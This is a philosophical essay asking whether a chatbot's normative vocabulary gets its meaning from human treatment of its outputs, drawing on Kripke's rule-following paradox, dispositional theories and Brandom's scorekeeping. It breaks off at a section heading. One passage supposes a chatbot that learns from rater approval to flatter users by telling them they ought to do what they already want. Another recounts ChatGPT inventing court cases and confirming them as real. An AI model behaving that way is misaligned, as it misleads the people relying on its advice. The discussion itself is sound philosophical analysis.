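# Whether an AI System's Normative Vocabulary Depends on How Humans Treat Its Outputs

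## What the question asks

Language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce words like "ought", "wrong" and "good" as readily as names and dates. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for advice about something she has been hiding from her sister, and it replies, "You ought to tell your sister the truth." From a friend, that sentence would be advice, and it would show that the friend thought it wrong to stay silent. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the sentence is advice, or shows any such judgment, when a machine produces it. They also disagree about where its meaning comes from, if it has any. One possible source is the way people grade, correct, rely on and argue with what such systems produce.

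The sentence raises three separate questions. What does "ought" mean in it? Does the system take any attitude in producing it, for instance by treating silence as wrong? And does the system have the concept of what a person ought to do?

Ordinary cases show that the answers can differ. An actor who speaks the line on stage uses "ought" with its usual meaning and has the concept, but he takes no view on what anybody's sister should hear. The same line is meaningful on a greeting card, though nobody supposes that the card has attitudes or concepts. A dinner guest who winces when his neighbour eats peas off a knife takes an attitude without using any word. An account of what "ought" means in the chatbot's reply therefore doesn't settle whether the chatbot has the concept or takes an attitude, and human treatment could matter to only one of the three.

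### Terms

Normative vocabulary is the words people use to say what is right, wrong, required, permitted or justified. "You ought to tell her" uses it, unlike "Your sister phoned on Tuesday." The vocabulary also covers non-moral judgments, such as "That sum is wrong" and "You have good reason to see a doctor."

A normative attitude is taking or treating a performance as correct or incorrect, or taking someone to be committed or entitled to something. A normative status is actually being correct, committed or entitled. A teacher who marks a correct sum wrong takes it to be incorrect, but its status is still correct. A passenger with a valid ticket is entitled to her seat even if the conductor misreads the date. Attitude and status are harder to separate in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) describes the philosopher Ásta's view that a baseball umpire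 confers on certain pitches the property of being a strike. Theories of norms differ on whether the correct use of a word is more like the sum, which is correct however the teacher marks it, or the strike, which on Ásta's view depends on the umpire's call.

A semantic attitude is an attitude about meaning, such as taking a word to apply to a case or taking one claim to follow from another. If the user replies, "I didn't lie to her, I just never mentioned it", she takes "lie" to exclude silence.

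Having a concept means being able to think of things as falling under it and, on many accounts, understanding what follows when they do. A child who can repeat the word "mortgage" but does not know that a mortgage involves a debt has the word without the concept. Philosophers disagree about how much a thinker must understand to have a concept.

Semantics describes what words and thoughts mean, while metasemantics explains what makes them have those meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies table manners in a distant community. She can describe which actions count as polite there, which corresponds to semantics. She can also ask what it is about the group that makes these rules, rather than others, govern it, which corresponds to metasemantics. Two people could agree entirely on what "You ought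 to tell your sister the truth" means and still disagree about whether the chatbot's sentence has that meaning because of how people treat the chatbot's outputs.

Derived meaning is meaning that something has only because others use or interpret it in a certain way. A road sign with a white bar on a red disc means "no entry" because road authorities and drivers use it that way. Philosophers often discuss this in terms of intentionality, which *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) describes as "aboutness". A belief can be about icebergs, for example, but an iceberg is not about anything. On a common view, a driver's belief that she may not enter a street is about the street in its own right, while the sign is about the street only because people like her use and interpret it that way. Some philosophers reject this distinction and hold that human thoughts also have only derived meaning.

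### How developers make a chatbot, and who responds to it

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large set of connected units with a numerical weight on each connection. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages in turning one into a chatbot. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and code. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error in these predictions. After "To be or not to", for example, a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. To generate text, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step.

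Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In the second stage, posttraining, developers train the model on selected examples of prompts with suitable responses. They then use people's rankings of responses to make the model's outputs more helpful, honest and harmless. The best-known method for this step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns raters' preferences into a numerical signal for adjusting the model's weights.

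A base model could presumably complete a letter to an advice column with "You ought to tell your sister the truth", since its training text contains plenty of such columns. It could do so before anyone had rated, corrected or answered any of its outputs. Most of this human treatment comes after the model has learned to produce such words.

Human treatment means what people do in response to a system's outputs, and different people do it at different times:

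- Raters compare responses during training. A rater might prefer "You ought to tell your sister the truth" to a reply that helps the user to keep up the story, and the preference feeds into the weights.
- Developers look at how the model behaves and decide what to retrain. If it lectures users about honesty when they ask for a recipe, they may change the examples or the instructions to raters.
- Users reply, object or act on what they read. An objection becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next reply, but it does not alter the weights unless developers later train on the conversation.
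- Third parties interpret outputs that were not addressed to them, as a journalist does who quotes the reply, or a researcher who labels it "moral advice".

These groups affect one another. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on meaning in societies that use AI systems to communicate, cites research on news coverage that presents language models as mind-like agents. It suggests that such descriptions plausibly affect how much authority users give the models' outputs and how readily users adopt them.

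### Causal and constitutive dependence

A coin depends on people in two ways. Its shape depends on them causally, because a press at the mint stamped it round, and it would stay round if everyone forgot about the mint. But the coin is also money, and neither its shape nor its metal makes it money. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the American philosopher John Searle (1995) groups money with property, governments and marriages as things that exist only because people believe they exist. He contrasts facts about them with "brute" facts, such as that Mount Everest has snow near its summit, which hold whatever anybody thinks. On this account, being money partly consists in people's acceptance, rather than just being an effect of it, as the coin's shape is an effect of the press. This kind of dependence is called constitutive.

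Philosophers disagree about which part of people's treatment of a coin makes it money. According to Vooys and Dick's *Money and Mental Contents*, Searle and the philosopher Francesco Guala differ over whether money is whatever people believe to be money or whatever acts like money. If Guala is right, the beliefs matter less than what happens when people pay and accept payment. But whether the coin is money would still depend on what people do with it, while its shape would not.

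Causal dependence means that human treatment helped bring about the chatbot's present use of a word. Constitutive dependence means that human treatment is part of what it is for the word to have its meaning, or for the chatbot's attitude to exist. Some causal dependence is hard to deny for a chatbot that developers have tuned on human rankings, although it would take experiments to find out how much the rankings changed its use of "ought". The constitutive claim does not follow from the causal one. Parents' corrections help cause a child to speak English, but it would take a further argument to show that those corrections are part of what it is for her words to mean what they do.

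The distinction is not always easy to apply. *Social Ontology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a clear historical example. The Battle of the Somme was part of the First World War, whereas the formation of the Triple Alliance, long before the war, was one of its causes. The entry also notes that some philosophers think causation is more like relations such as composition than most metaphysicians allow.

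Constitutive dependence also leaves open whether the meaning of "ought" in an output depends on how people treat that particular output or on how they treat the system's outputs in general. A coin forgotten at the bottom of a fountain is still money because people accept coins of that kind. Similarly, a defender of constitutive dependence can say that people's treatment of a chatbot's outputs in general fixes what "ought" means in each of them, even in those nobody has read.

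### Past treatment, present treatment and the training text

Causes usually come before their effects, but a fact can depend constitutively on the past or the present. Money seems to depend on present attitudes. Leezenberg (2011), reviewing Searle's work, notes that serious consequences such as hyperinflation follow as soon as people stop believing in the value of money. In Searle's theory, institutional facts at a given time depend on the community's attitudes at that time, together with a residue of earlier history that he calls the "background".

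Other things seem to depend constitutively on the past. A mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, and a mental state is a memory of a wedding only if the wedding helped to cause it. A person is President of the United States only if an election has taken place. Metaphysicians disagree about whether examples like these show that what a thing is can depend on its history.

The two distinctions are therefore independent of each other. Each cell of the table pairs an everyday case with a parallel claim about the chatbot. The chatbot claims in the bottom row are hypotheses that someone might defend.

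| | Dependence on the past | Dependence on the present |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A press made the coin round. Raters' rankings made the chatbot readier to recommend honesty. | A hand keeps the coin warm. A user's objection changes the chatbot's next reply. |
| Constitutive | A mark is a footprint only if a foot made it. "Ought" has its meaning partly because people rated earlier outputs. | A coin is money only while people accept such coins. "Ought" has its meaning only while people rely on, challenge or interpret the outputs. |

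The difference between past and present treatment matters most for a model whose weights no longer change. If the meaning of a chatbot's "ought" depends on past ratings, the word keeps its meaning after people stop rating the outputs. But if it depends on how people treat the outputs now, the word could lose its meaning without any change to the weights.

A further kind of dependence on people is easy to confuse with both. The model learned the word "ought" from text written by people who had spent their lives correcting one another about what people ought to do. That history may well explain why the word means anything, but it is not treatment of the system's outputs, because those people were responding to each other, mostly before the system existed. The examples that developers select for posttraining are not treatment either when people wrote the responses, since they show the model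 what to produce rather than respond to something it produced. A rater's ranking of two replies from the model is treatment in the full sense, because it responds to the model's own outputs.

The distinction between a system's training text and people's treatment of its outputs can blur over time. If users post a chatbot's replies online with angry comments underneath, and developers later train a new model on those pages, the comments are both treatment of the old model's outputs and training text for the new one. The distinction still holds for any single system, so one can hold that the chatbot's "ought" gets its meaning from human beings but none of it from how they treat the chatbot.

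### The main answers

Several accounts of what gives words meaning do not include how people treat a chatbot's outputs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that the chatbot's sentence means anything, because meaning requires speakers' intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the sentence does have meaning, and distinguishes what words mean from what a speaker means by them. Millière and Buckner report Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model's words can refer to things in the world if the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right historical links to those things. They also report Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning lies in a concept's role within a network of other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

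Other answers give people's responses or standards a larger role. Mollo and Millière argue that tuning on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. *Technohybridism* reports the linguist Stephen Cowley's view that people add the meaning when they take up the output. The computational linguist Schlangen (2022) proposes that language rests on public and authoritative standards for doing things right. The philosopher Robert Brandom traces normative statuses to community members' attitudes towards one another, and he calls their tracking of each other's commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping".

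Other answers concern normative words in particular. Brandom (2018) holds that people who use such words do something other than describe the world. In *A Pragmatic Account of Linguistic Meaning for Moral Vocabulary*, Wilk (2019) explains the meaning of moral words by the norms that govern their use, including norms about who has the authority to say them.

Sceptics hold that ascribing beliefs or desires to a language model is a category error, while milder sceptics treat such talk as a useful fiction. Cappelen and Dever disagree. They think that because people routinely say that a chatbot answered a question, we are justified in ascribing to it the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes.

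Drawing on Brandom, Sambrotta (2026) concludes in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* that understanding depends on normative statuses that current models lack. An opponent could reply that a model has a concept once its internal states play the right role in its processing, whatever status people give the model.

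## Why a machine's behaviour alone may not fix what its words mean

An argument that goes back to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein casts doubt on the natural view that a chatbot's own behaviour gives its words their meaning, so that its "ought" means whatever fits the way it uses the word. The argument applies to people as much as to machines. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) states the paradox that a rule cannot determine what anyone should do, because one can interpret it to fit any course of action. Suppose a pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. What she has written fits both the rule "add 2", which makes the next number 12, and the rule "add 2 until you reach 10, then add 3", which makes it 13, so she may be following either.

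The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed the paradox into a detailed argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented the argument as it had struck him when he read Wittgenstein, without endorsing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's example is addition. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

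- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer for every sum she has ever done. For example, 12 plus 10 and 12 quus 10 are both 22. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she meant quus all along, she should now answer 5.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic asks what fact about the speaker makes it true that she meant plus. Such a fact would have to pick out plus rather than quus, and show why 125 is the answer she should give, rather than just the one she will give. The sceptic does not doubt that 68 and 57 make 125, or that she remembers her past sums correctly.

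Saying that she was following an instruction doesn't answer the sceptic. Perhaps she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But she has only counted a limited number of heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the same results as counting for all of those heaps and different results for larger ones. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about any further instruction on how to count.

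### "Ought" and "quought"

The argument does not depend on numbers. Suppose developers train a chatbot on text in which people talk about promises in the usual way. It learns to say that a woman who has promised to repay a loan ought to repay it, unless the lender releases her from the promise. Now define "quought" so that it agrees with "ought" about everything except one kind of promise:

- If nobody has copied the woman since she made the promise, she quought to keep it whenever she ought to keep it.
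- If a machine has since copied her into two people, neither of them quought to keep it.

Suppose also that at least one of the two copies ought to repay the loan, so that the two words differ in meaning. No machine can copy people, so "ought" and "quought" agree about every promise that anyone has made. The training text may well contain philosophy or science fiction about copied people, but then the sceptic can choose a situation that nobody has written about. When the chatbot says "You ought to keep your promise", its past use of "ought" fits both meanings.

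Moral words add a complication because people could disagree about what the copies owe, whereas arithmetic settles that 68 and 57 make 125. Someone who thinks that neither copy owes anything may still mean "ought" by "ought" and be wrong about morality. Asking the chatbot about the copies would therefore not show what it means by "ought". If it replied that neither had to repay the loan, it might be correctly applying "quought" or making a moral mistake about what the copies ought to do.

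Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) say in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that a language model's training data plays the same part as the woman's past sums. They report that models that had learned addition were almost always correct on numbers up to the longest length in their training, but that accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. They also examined six ways of improving performance on longer numbers. Many extended the range, but none removed the collapse.

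This is good evidence that the models had not acquired a procedure for adding numbers of any length. It is weaker evidence about what the plus sign meant in their outputs, since a child who gets lost in a ten-digit sum can still mean addition by it. Success would not have refuted the sceptic either, because the answers of a model that added correctly up to a thousand digits would fit both addition and a function that differs from addition at a thousand and one digits. Barman and colleagues accept this and conclude that success on any finite set of test cases does not by itself show that a model has acquired the rule.

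### Kripke on machines and malfunction

Engineers can open up a machine and see how it works, but Kripke denied that this makes a machine better placed than a person to answer the sceptic. He did so briefly in his book and at greater length in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) explains from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. In the lecture, Kripke spoke for himself and attacked functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is its role among causes and effects, whatever it is made of. One version compares mental states to the states of a computer program, which can run on gears or electronic circuits.

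A multiplication program, considered as a piece of mathematics, gives the product of any two numbers, but no physical machine can do that, because its storage is limited and it eventually wears out. All the outputs a machine ever produces therefore fit other functions besides multiplication. Burgess gives the example of "nultiplication", which yields the product for numbers below some limit N and zero otherwise. If N is larger than any number anyone will ever multiply, nobody will ever see an output that distinguishes nultiplication from multiplication.

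If a gear sticks and an adding machine shows 5 for 68 + 57, its owner will say that it has malfunctioned and would have shown 125 in working order. But the machine's physics does not determine what counts as working order. Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra Computationalism* that, relative to an eccentric program, a machine with a stuck gear could be doing exactly what it should, and one whose gear turned freely could be malfunctioning. "This machine is malfunctioning" is short for "This machine is malfunctioning if we consider it as running program T." Physical facts may settle whether the machine departs from T, but they do not settle whether T is the program it should be running.

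In *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, Jeff Buechner (2011) describes a circularity in finding out which function a machine computes. People have to set aside the machine's breakdowns and consider how it would ideally behave, but they cannot tell what counts as a breakdown unless they already know which function it computes.

People rarely notice this problem because they know what calculators are for. A calculator's designer intended it to add, so displaying 5 instead of 125 is a fault. Kripke contrasts this with a machine that "just fell from the sky", where nothing would determine what it was supposed to do because it had no designer.

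The same reasoning applies to the chatbot's "ought". Suppose it tells both copies of the woman that they need not repay the loan. Its developers can call this a fault only if the chatbot should be using the word to mean "ought" rather than "quought". On Kripke's argument, neither the weights nor the chips determine which it should mean. If the developers' intentions do, the chatbot's "ought" has derived meaning, as a road sign does.

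But Burgess also applies the argument to the brain, which no human designed, and *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) concludes that no physical thing can objectively follow a logical or mathematical rule through its physical properties alone. If people nevertheless mean multiplication rather than nultiplication, something other than the physics of their brains must determine that. The argument does not show that a chatbot must lack whatever determines what people mean.

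Some philosophers reject Kripke's argument even for machines. Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that the usual definition of what it is for a physical system to compute is not circular. Burgess finds the argument convincing against the comparison with computer programs, but cannot see how it extends to versions of functionalism that define mental states directly by their causes and effects.

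### Ideal conditions

The most widely discussed reply to Kripke is that meaning depends on what a speaker is disposed to say, as well as on what she has said. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, the woman would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year. According to this reply, to mean plus is to have dispositions of this kind.

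Kripke's sceptic objects that dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are so long that nobody could take them in before dying. The sceptic also objects that people have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of a woman, Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she doesn't mean plus, and 28 is the correct answer. The sceptic's third objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will say, not what she should say. This is related to Brandom's criticism of "regularism", the view that norms are just regularities in behaviour.

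Defenders of the reply appeal to ideal conditions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn points out that a glass has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Similarly, the woman might have a disposition to add numbers too long to read in her lifetime. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, but she would need a brain the size of the universe to add them. With a brain like that she could also beat the world chess champion, but nobody would conclude from that that she has the potential to win the title.

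Jared Warren tries to account for mistakes by counting only a speaker's stable dispositions in normal situations, such as when she is not drunk or exhausted. Critics reply that a clear-headed speaker who stably gives sums might still mean something quus-like and be answering wrongly. To rule that out, Warren would have to specify that in normal situations she means plus, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

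A trained network avoids part of the difficulty about finitude. After training, its weights and code define a probability for every next token after every prompt that fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. There are finitely many such prompts, and engineers can run the network on any of them. But even complete knowledge of its responses would not show which of them were mistakes. Suppose the people who rate a chatbot's answers like being told they are in the right, and the chatbot learns to tell all users that they ought to do whatever they already want to do. If it does this reliably, a simple dispositional theory implies that its "ought" means something like "want to", and that its flattery is therefore true.

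If the dispositional reply worked, the network's meanings would not depend constitutively on its makers. The makers would have helped to cause its dispositions, but the meanings would depend on the dispositions themselves. But someone has to specify which conditions are ideal, and that is hard to do for a chatbot without relying on what people want from it. Developers can let it answer at once or have it generate pages of reasoning first. They can make it pick the most probable token every time or sample from several probable ones. If they call the settings that produce better answers "ideal", they have already used a standard for what a good answer is.

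### Natural properties and selected functions

The philosopher David Lewis (1983) thought that the world itself could rule out quus. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals", he argued that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them are really alike. Cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of "quadding" are not, because quadding treats small numbers one way and large ones another. Of the meanings that fit what a speaker does, the most natural is the best candidate for what she means. By the same reasoning, "quought" is a worse candidate than "ought" because it makes an arbitrary exception for copied people.

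If Lewis is right, a chatbot's words can have a meaning without a designer giving them one. Its outputs rule out some candidate meanings, and its words mean whichever remaining candidate is most natural, in the sense of best matching the structure of reality. But Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions, and moral properties raise a similar doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people usually know what they mean without having to work out which meaning is most natural. That objection is weaker for a chatbot, since it is an open question whether a chatbot knows what it means.

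Trained networks raise a further difficulty, because Lewis's principle counts against meanings with arbitrary exceptions and "what raters would approve of" has none. That meaning may even fit the chatbot's training better than "what people ought to do", since raters sometimes approve of bad advice. To defend the second meaning, one would have to show that it picks out a property natural enough to make up for the poorer fit. Some philosophers who think moral facts hold independently of anyone's opinion might accept that it does, but many other philosophers would not.

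Another reply appeals to biology. A heart that stops pumping seems to be malfunctioning even if nobody designed it. One explanation is that hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping is what they are for. Burgess objects that natural selection involves no agent or purpose, so a Darwinian can say that hearts pump blood but not that they are for pumping it. Defenders of selected functions hold that a function requires only the right history, not anyone's purpose.

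Training gives a network a history of selection as well, because the procedure keeps changes to the weights that improve its results. That history could give parts of the network a function even if nobody intended the particular rule the network follows. But the makers chose what counted as an improvement, partly by using raters' judgments, so what the network's words mean would still depend on what the makers did. It is also hard to use a history of selection to settle whether the network means "ought" or "quought". The two words agree on every case in training, so anything in the network that produced good results by tracking one would have produced the same results by tracking the other.

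### Whose intention, if nobody wrote the rule?

Kripke's argument makes the designer's intention the standard for what a machine should do. With a conventional program, people usually know where to find that standard. *Computational Intention* describes how programmers treat a logical expression as a program's specification, then run the program and check whether it behaves as predicted. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Lynne Rudder Baker argues more generally that every artefact must have an intended function, and that a telephone's malfunctions are as real as the telephone.

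Nobody wrote a specification for a chatbot's "ought". Developers wrote the training code and chose the text and the raters, but the training procedure set the weights. The relevant intention may be the goal that developers gave this procedure. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) takes this view of *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented and, when asked, had confirmed were real. According to Sarma, ChatGPT did not malfunction, because it was producing the kind of confident, well-formatted text that its training rewarded. If so, a chatbot that said "You ought to lie to your sister" would not be malfunctioning either, as long as raters liked such answers.

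But ChatGPT's developers presumably also wanted it to tell people the truth, and by that standard the invented cases were failures. The same output can therefore be a success or a failure depending on which of the developers' intentions sets the standard, and Kripke's argument does not establish which one should.

Developers might instead intend the chatbot to use "ought" as English speakers do. An intention can set a standard that the person who has it can't spell out. A diner who asks for "the same as the next table" has ordered a particular dish without knowing which one. The developers' intention would then matter, but the standard it set would depend mostly on what English speakers mean by "ought", and it would help only if they mean something definite. The developers have never met any copied people, so the sceptic can ask whether they, too, mean "ought" or "quought".

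Developers' intentions also differ from how people treat a chatbot's outputs, since developers can intend it to give honest advice before it has produced any. Someone could therefore accept Kripke's argument about machines and still deny that rating, correcting or relying on a chatbot's outputs affects what those outputs mean. In practice, though, developers may discover what they want only when they see an answer they dislike. If they then retrain the model, their treatment of its outputs helps make their intention more definite.

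### Acceptance by a community

Kripke also describes a "sceptical solution", which he attributes to Wittgenstein. On this view, the sceptic is right that no fact about a speaker makes it the case that she means plus, but talk of meaning is not therefore empty. The view explains "Jones means plus by 'plus'" in terms of when people are justified in saying this and what use it is to them, rather than what would make it true.

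Other speakers are justified in saying what Jones means by a word if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if his mistakes are not often bizarre. In Kripke's example, a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" and watches him count out five red apples. She may say that the grocer means five by "five", and it is useful to know that she can rely on him. She would lose that justification if he started giving bizarre answers.

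This solution gives other people an essential role. If a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone on his island since birth called things "green", whatever seemed green to him would count as green, because nobody would be there to disagree. In a community, others could tell him he was wrong.

On this solution, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the community's agreement entitles people to say that Jones means plus, but it does not create a fact that he does. So the way people treat a word's use does not, in any simple way, make the word mean what it does. Critics think this position undermines itself. They argue that statements about meaning can themselves be used correctly or incorrectly, so there must be some fact about which uses are correct.

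Nothing in these conditions requires a brain, a childhood or a designer, so a machine could apparently meet them. A chatbot that says people ought to repay loans and ought not to poison their neighbours agrees with its users in the simple cases, and its mistakes in hard cases usually resemble ones a person might make. Users also have a practical reason to say that it means what they mean by "ought", since this helps them decide whether to take its advice. If it began to recommend poisoning, they would no longer be justified in saying that it shares their meaning, even if its developers had always intended it to give good advice.

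Barman and colleagues argue that an ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. *Machines of Meaning* (2024), which also applies Wittgenstein's paradox to language models, likewise emphasises interaction, predicting that it will bring individuals' ways of using language closer together. Barman and colleagues' contrast is fair for a model that answers test questions, but less so for a chatbot in conversation, because a user's objection can change its next reply. Unless developers train on the exchange, however, the chatbot may repeat the mistake with the next user, whereas a grocer would probably remember the complaint.

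Blackburn objects that a community is no better off than Crusoe. Its members' dispositions are also finite, so their agreement fits both plus and some quus-like function, and whatever seems right to all of them will count as right. In the case of the copied woman's promise, people who agree about ordinary promises may be entitled to say that the chatbot means what they do by "ought", but their agreement doesn't settle what anyone should say about the two copies. If copying people became possible, lenders and courts would have to decide which copy owed the money before anyone could check whether the chatbot's answers agreed with theirs.

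## Norms that come from treating performances as correct

Robert Brandom gives people's responses a larger role than Kripke's sceptical solution does. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that being committed to a claim, being entitled to it and using a word correctly are normative statuses that exist because people treat one another as having them. If he is right, people's treatment of a chatbot's "ought" could be part of what makes the word subject to norms, rather than just a response to norms that apply to it anyway.

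### Rules and regularities

Brandom first rejects two simpler views of norms. The first, regulism, holds that all norms are explicit rules, so a performance is correct only if it follows a rule that someone could state. Brandom objects, following Wittgenstein, that people must apply rules and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a chatbot's developers write the instruction "Tell users that they ought to do something only when they have a strong reason to do it." To follow it, someone has to tell strong reasons from weak ones. Another rule might define a strong reason as one that would move a sensible person, but then someone has to identify the sensible people. If every correct application of a rule required another rule, nobody could correctly apply the first. Some performances must therefore be correct or incorrect before anyone formulates a rule about them.

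Regularism, which identifies norms with regularities in behaviour, avoids this regress but has trouble explaining what counts as a mistake. In Kripke's example, the woman's past sums fit both plus and quus, so they do not settle whether 5 would be a mistake for 68 + 57. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering problem. A regularist could reply that she should be following the simpler pattern, but "should" already assumes the norm that the regularity was supposed to explain.

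### How attitudes create statuses

Brandom argues instead that norms are implicit in what people do, especially in how they assess what others do. In one of his examples, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. Nobody needs to have stated this rule. People treat entering without a leaf as incorrect by beating the offender with sticks. They might instead bar him from the weekly festival, a punishment that itself changes what he may do. A chatbot can't be beaten, but a user who catches it giving bad advice can stop taking its word, and so withdraw an entitlement she had granted it.

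Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, traces this approach to Kant and Hegel. Kant thought that people make themselves responsible for their judgments by making them, and he treated their authority to do so as a basic fact about creatures like us. Hegel thought people achieve this authority socially, by recognising one another as authoritative and responsible, and that this recognition has to be reciprocal. A user may recognise a chatbot as committed to its advice, but that leaves open whether the chatbot recognises her as committed to anything.

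Brandom says that normative attitudes "institute" normative statuses. People can still acquire commitments they did not intend to acquire. According to MacFarlane's *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (2009), undertaking a commitment means doing something that entitles others to attribute it to you. Brandom's example is an eighteenth-century recruit who takes "the Queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer. Officers sometimes slipped the coin to men who were too drunk to know what they were accepting, and these men were still committed to serve, because accepting it counted as joining the army.

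Still, attributing a status to someone is not enough to give it to them. If the officer lies about having handed over a coin, he treats the man as a soldier without being entitled to. A status depends on which attitudes are proper, and propriety is itself normative. The charge that Brandom's account is circular starts from this point.

The shilling example also suggests why someone might attribute commitments to a chatbot without first finding out what goes on inside it. If telling a user "You ought to tell your sister the truth" entitles the user to hold the chatbot to that statement, the chatbot has undertaken a commitment. But the drunken recruit was already a person whom others could hold to his promises and debts, and the chatbot may not be eligible to undertake commitments.

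### Keeping score on the chatbot's advice

Suppose that the user sold her late mother's ring a year ago and has never mentioned it to her sister. The chatbot says, "You ought to tell your sister the truth." For Brandom, understanding this claim means knowing what its speaker is committed to, what would entitle the speaker to it and what is incompatible with it. MacFarlane gives his definitions of the three relations:

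- One claim commits a speaker to another if commitment to the first counts as commitment to the second.
- One claim entitles a speaker to another if entitlement to the first counts as entitlement to the second, unless something else defeats it.
- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

The chatbot's claim commits its speaker to "You ought not to keep hiding the sale from her" and "You have a reason to tell her." The claim is incompatible with "You may keep the sale secret for good" and "You have no reason to tell her." The speaker could become entitled to the claim by pointing out that half the ring belonged to the sister, or that she has asked what happened to it. The speaker might lose either entitlement if it turned out that the sister had begged the family never to speak to her about their mother's things again.

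Most of these steps are what Brandom calls material inferences, which are good because of what the words mean rather than their logical form. *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms* (Wu 2022), an undergraduate honours thesis, gives the example of moving from "Jane is taller than Jones" to "Jones is shorter than Jane." Inferences about what people owe one another are more open to dispute, which is one reason two people can keep different scores in the same conversation.

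In scorekeeping, each participant tracks what the others are committed and entitled to. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom defines the significance of a speech act as the difference it makes to the commitments and entitlements that people attribute and acknowledge. MacFarlane imagines a player who keeps a notebook with a page for every other player. The player lists commitments in a red column and entitlements in a yellow one, and a claim that appears only in the red column is grounds for a sanction.

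If the user keeps such a notebook, she has to decide whether to record the advice on a new page for the chatbot or on the page of its provider, the company that offers the service.

| What happens | The chatbot bears the commitment | The provider bears the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot says that the user ought to tell her sister the truth. | The chatbot is committed to this and to "You ought not to keep hiding the sale." It is entitled to both by default. | The company is committed and entitled to the same claims, though nobody who works there has heard of the ring. |
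| The user asks why, since the ring was hers to sell. | The chatbot is still committed, but it loses its default entitlement. | The company loses its default entitlement. |
| The chatbot answers that half the ring was her sister's, and the user accepts this. | The chatbot regains its entitlement. | The company regains its entitlement through a reason that no employee gave. |
| An hour later, the chatbot says that she may keep the sale secret for good. | The chatbot is committed to incompatible claims and entitled to neither. | The company is committed to incompatible claims and entitled to neither. |
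| The user objects, and the chatbot withdraws its later advice. | The chatbot loses the later commitment and can again be entitled to the earlier one. | The company loses the later commitment only if the chatbot can withdraw claims on its behalf. |

The entries change in much the same way on both pages, so the user cannot decide which page to use from the rules for updating the score. The choice matters more when she considers other conversations. If another customer describes an identical situation and the chatbot tells him that silence is fine, the company is committed to both pieces of advice, and with millions of customers its page would soon be full of contradictions. She can avoid this for the chatbot by opening a new page for each conversation, but then the commitment belongs to something that lasts only as long as the conversation, rather than to the model that every customer uses.

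The company might reply that it never vouched for each piece of advice, and that its terms of service warn customers about mistakes. A scorekeeper who accepted this could attribute a narrower commitment to the company, such as "This chatbot's advice is usually worth considering." That would be less plausible in other cases, such as when an airline's chatbot promises a refund, because most customers will expect the airline to pay.

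If the user concludes that she ought to tell her sister, she becomes committed to that conclusion herself, whether or not anyone else is. Her friends can then ask her why, and "a chatbot told me" may not satisfy them.

MacFarlane points out that scorekeepers apply their own view of what supports what. This makes it easier than it may seem to credit a chatbot with entitlement. If Tom says that an apple is ripe and someone challenges him, he can regain his entitlement by saying that it is a red Winesap, even if he never inferred its ripeness from that or saw any connection between the two. Similarly, the user can count "Half the ring was your sister's" as entitling the chatbot to its advice without knowing whether anything in the model connected the two sentences. The score is therefore poor evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

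### The argument that people confer normative standing

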